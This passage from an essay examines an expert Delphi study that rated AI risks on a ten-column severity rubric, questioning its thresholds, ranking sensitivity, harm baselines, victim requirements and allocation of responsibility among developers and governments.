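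| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The remaining columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, harmful content, discrimination, human rights and privacy. In effect, the rubric combines several conceptions of harm. Deaths and financial losses can be counted toward a welfare total, while the columns on rights and discrimination reflect claims that people hold. Democratic norms are a shared good, and their collapse also puts people in someone else's power.

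The rows imply some odd exchange rates. Election interference is in the same row as a loss of $10,000, and the overthrow of a country's democracy is in the same row as a loss of $100 million. The severe row runs from 100 deaths and $100 million, or $1 million per death, to a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The catastrophic row then starts at $100,000 per death.

Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also think that experts may find it easier to imagine an attack reaching one of these thresholds than a gradual social change doing so, which could have lowered the scores of slow harms. They adjusted the rubric in response to six experts who thought aloud while testing it, but they say that agreeing on a proper scale would need a separate Delphi study.

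The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes an automated tool for rating reported incidents in the same ten categories on a similar scale, also does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". Incidents can be counted separately in each category without assuming this equivalence, but a Delphi study that gives each risk a single average has to assume it.

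The rubric does count some losses that are very small for each person. A hundred billion dollars spread over the world's eight billion people is $12.50 each, so an AI system that cost everyone $2.50 a year for five years would count as a catastrophe. But someone first has to express the loss in money. The rubric has no column for public knowledge, and its nearest entry, a "global breakdown of truth and trust", is listed as the worst form of harmful content.

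### Scoring the four earlier cases

The four invented cases from the previous section show where the rubric fails. If each of the 1,000 people wrongly refused benefits loses $5,000, the total is $5 million, which is substantial.

If an hour of a programmer's time is worth $50, the 5 million programmers who each lose ten hours a year lose $2.5 billion together, which is a severe harm if one counts a single year. Over five years they lose $12.5 billion, which fits no level because the severe level ends at $10 billion and the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion. The gap exists because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after learning that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses in the gap. Others seem to have divided $100 billion by five and treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic. Counting by the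 year or over the whole period can change the level of a harm that recurs every year, but not that of a single attack.

The court's backlog is harder to place on the scale. A rater might decide that it undermines democratic institutions, which would make it substantial, or that nobody's democratic rights have suffered, and call it negligible.

The country whose people gradually lose influence over their government could receive almost any score, and two experts who agreed on every fact could differ by three levels. Its institutions have stopped doing what voters want, which sounds like a severe breakdown. But the country still holds elections, nobody has suppressed votes and no dictator has taken over, so a careful reader of the rubric could give it the lowest level.

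### How easily the order changes

An expert might give a risk a 20% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial, 30% of severe and 10% of catastrophic. Her mean severity is

0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.3

If half her severe cases were authoritarian takeovers in single countries and the rubric classed these as catastrophic, 15 of her 100 points would move up a level. Her mean would rise to 3.45 and the probability she gives to catastrophe from 10% to 25%, even though her expectations about the world had not changed.

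That 0.15 shift is three times the difference between the first and fifth risks in the study. If everyone who rated false information had moved just five points up one level, its mean would have matched the highest on the list. Changing the democracy column would probably raise the score for power centralization more than the score for weapons, because more of the worst cases of power centralization involve democracy. The order of the top five is therefore weak evidence of which risk is worst.

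Another weakness of the average is that it treats every step between levels as equal, so moving from minor to substantial harm counts as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. But the first might kill 50 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 on average.

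The scale also has no level above catastrophic. If lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, a 10% chance of it still adds only 0.5 to a risk's mean, the same as a 10% chance of a million deaths. Correcting this would favour the risks with the worst outcomes, which could include engineered pandemics as well as power centralization.

A different group of experts also rated each risk. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 71 in false information, and these groups may have been more or less pessimistic than the others. Since the experts' answers differed most about the chance of catastrophe, small gaps between risks could easily be due to who rated them.

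Despite these doubts, the results support the more modest finding that experts, given a table that let them compare the harms, did not treat damage to knowledge or the concentration of power as minor compared with weapons. A regulator who ignored such harms because they lack individual victims could not cite expert opinion as support.

### Harm compared with what?

One panellist asked whether the scale measured "absolute harm" or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic efforts, don't resolve this question about baselines because both include AI. Comparing them shows how much harm the experts expect mitigation to prevent, but not how much harm AI adds.

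The panellist's example was a formula that hospitals use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so members of those groups miss out on transplants and die waiting. Compared with a perfect test, the formula might cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, it is unclear whether the harm is larger or smaller.

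The same ambiguity affects financial losses. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe under the rubric even in a future where most people were flourishing. Unlike a welfare total, the rubric counts losses but not gains.

Several comments on fraud and cybercrime seem to count all the harm from these crimes, including crimes that would have happened without AI. In the earlier example of telephone fraud, this would mean attributing all 130 robberies to the voice-cloning tool instead of only the extra 30. Another panellist, by contrast, used the present as a baseline and suggested that people already believe so much false information that AI may not make the problem much worse.

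This makes the ratings hard to compare, because an expert on fraud can estimate a total from crime figures, while an expert on shared knowledge has to imagine what people would have known without AI. But it doesn't show that the ratings are too high or too low overall.

### Does the scale require a victim?

Part of the rubric comes from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase developed it after CSET had annotated about 100 reported incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines an AI harm as a harm, or a reasonable probability of one, that an "entity" experiences and that can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour.

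Their definition does not require that anyone can name the victim. An entity can be a person, place or thing, including a group, company, government agency or the natural environment. A court could therefore be a victim, and so could the question-and-answer website, even if nobody knew who its decline had harmed.

Annotators for the AI Incident Database who use CSET's categories do record whether a harm has a "potentially identifiable specific entity". They answer yes if someone could in principle identify the victim, even if nobody has, and no if the victims can only be described as a class. The pensioners whom fraudsters robbed would count, because each is a particular person even if no record shows which of them the tool harmed, but students who might have found an answer on the website probably would not.

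The required link to AI excludes more of the harms discussed here than the word "entity" does. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events in which the harm would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. For them, it is not enough that AI was part of a larger system that caused harm. Many harms to shared goods fail this test, as each of the two merged fires does.

The framework also separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as loss of trust. It does not rank one above the other, but Hoffmann and Frase expect records of tangible harm to be more consistent because people agree more easily on whether it occurred. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) say in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the framework approaches harm largely from a safety perspective.

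MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents on a version of the ten-column scale that adds a category for harm to knowledge. Its makers warn that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Experts can use past cases to estimate the damage from cybercrime, but they have no comparable record for these slow harms. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as power centralization.

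### One death and many small losses

The "identified-victim effect" is the tendency to do more for one particular person in need than for a larger number of people known only as a statistic. It probably didn't dominate the panel's answers, because neither fraud nor discrimination, which both have particular victims, is among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns.

That is weak evidence that the experts were free of the bias. They worked from a table of deaths and dollars, which may have corrected for a bias that would reappear when a minister reads about harms in a newspaper. To test for it, researchers would have to describe the same harm to two groups and mention a particular victim to only one of them, which Saeri and colleagues were not trying to do.

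Individual cases also led some experts to rule out lower levels of harm. One panellist gave no points to minor harm from competition between AI companies, and cited a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The rubric counts a single death as at least substantial harm, so an expert who attributes one to competition cannot expect only minor harm. Another expert argued that a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases can easily cost a client $10,000, which is enough to rule out the lowest level.

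A harm with a known victim therefore has a minimum score that no argument about the future can lower. The decline of the website has no such minimum. Even if people lose billions of dollars' worth of time because of it, no single case proves the loss, so a sceptical expert can still put all her points on negligible.

### Who the experts think should act

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. They rated AI users and the affected public (people affected by AI without using it) as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, compared with 2 or 3 for the affected public.

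Saeri and colleagues observe that the same division exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent it. Mandatory standards and liability give the responsible parties in those industries a reason to act, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

The ratings are a limited measure of duties because they combine obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm) into a single score for responsibility. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation. In the case of the website, the programmers who left contributed to the harm, while the companies have the skills and resources to address it.

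Some panellists disagreed about what responsibility means. One compared chatbot makers to solar-panel makers, who owe nothing to unemployed coal miners, and argued that firms should look after the call-centre staff they replace. Another rated governments minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court. On this view, a regulator's job is to make others act. Other panellists thought governments more responsible than companies, since only governments can write and enforce the rules. Saeri and colleagues regard such disagreements as largely about values, so they do not expect more data to resolve them.

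Saeri and colleagues also worry that spreading responsibility widely could create an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a duty and none carries it out. Sharing can help if each actor adds its own safeguard. But developers and governments, the two groups at the top of the list, could fail together, because competition discourages developers from being careful and gives them a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules. Saeri and colleagues therefore want these two groups to keep the main responsibility, with everyone else providing extra layers of protection.

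For slow harms, someone still has to turn that advice into specific duties. If the same two groups score 4 or 5 on almost everything, a legislature learns whom to regulate but not whether to require an archive, a published forecast or a limit on market share. Power centralization is the hardest case, because the companies most responsible for preventing it also stand to gain from it. One panellist called it perhaps the most stubborn of the risks for that reason, and doubted that technical measures alone could reverse it.
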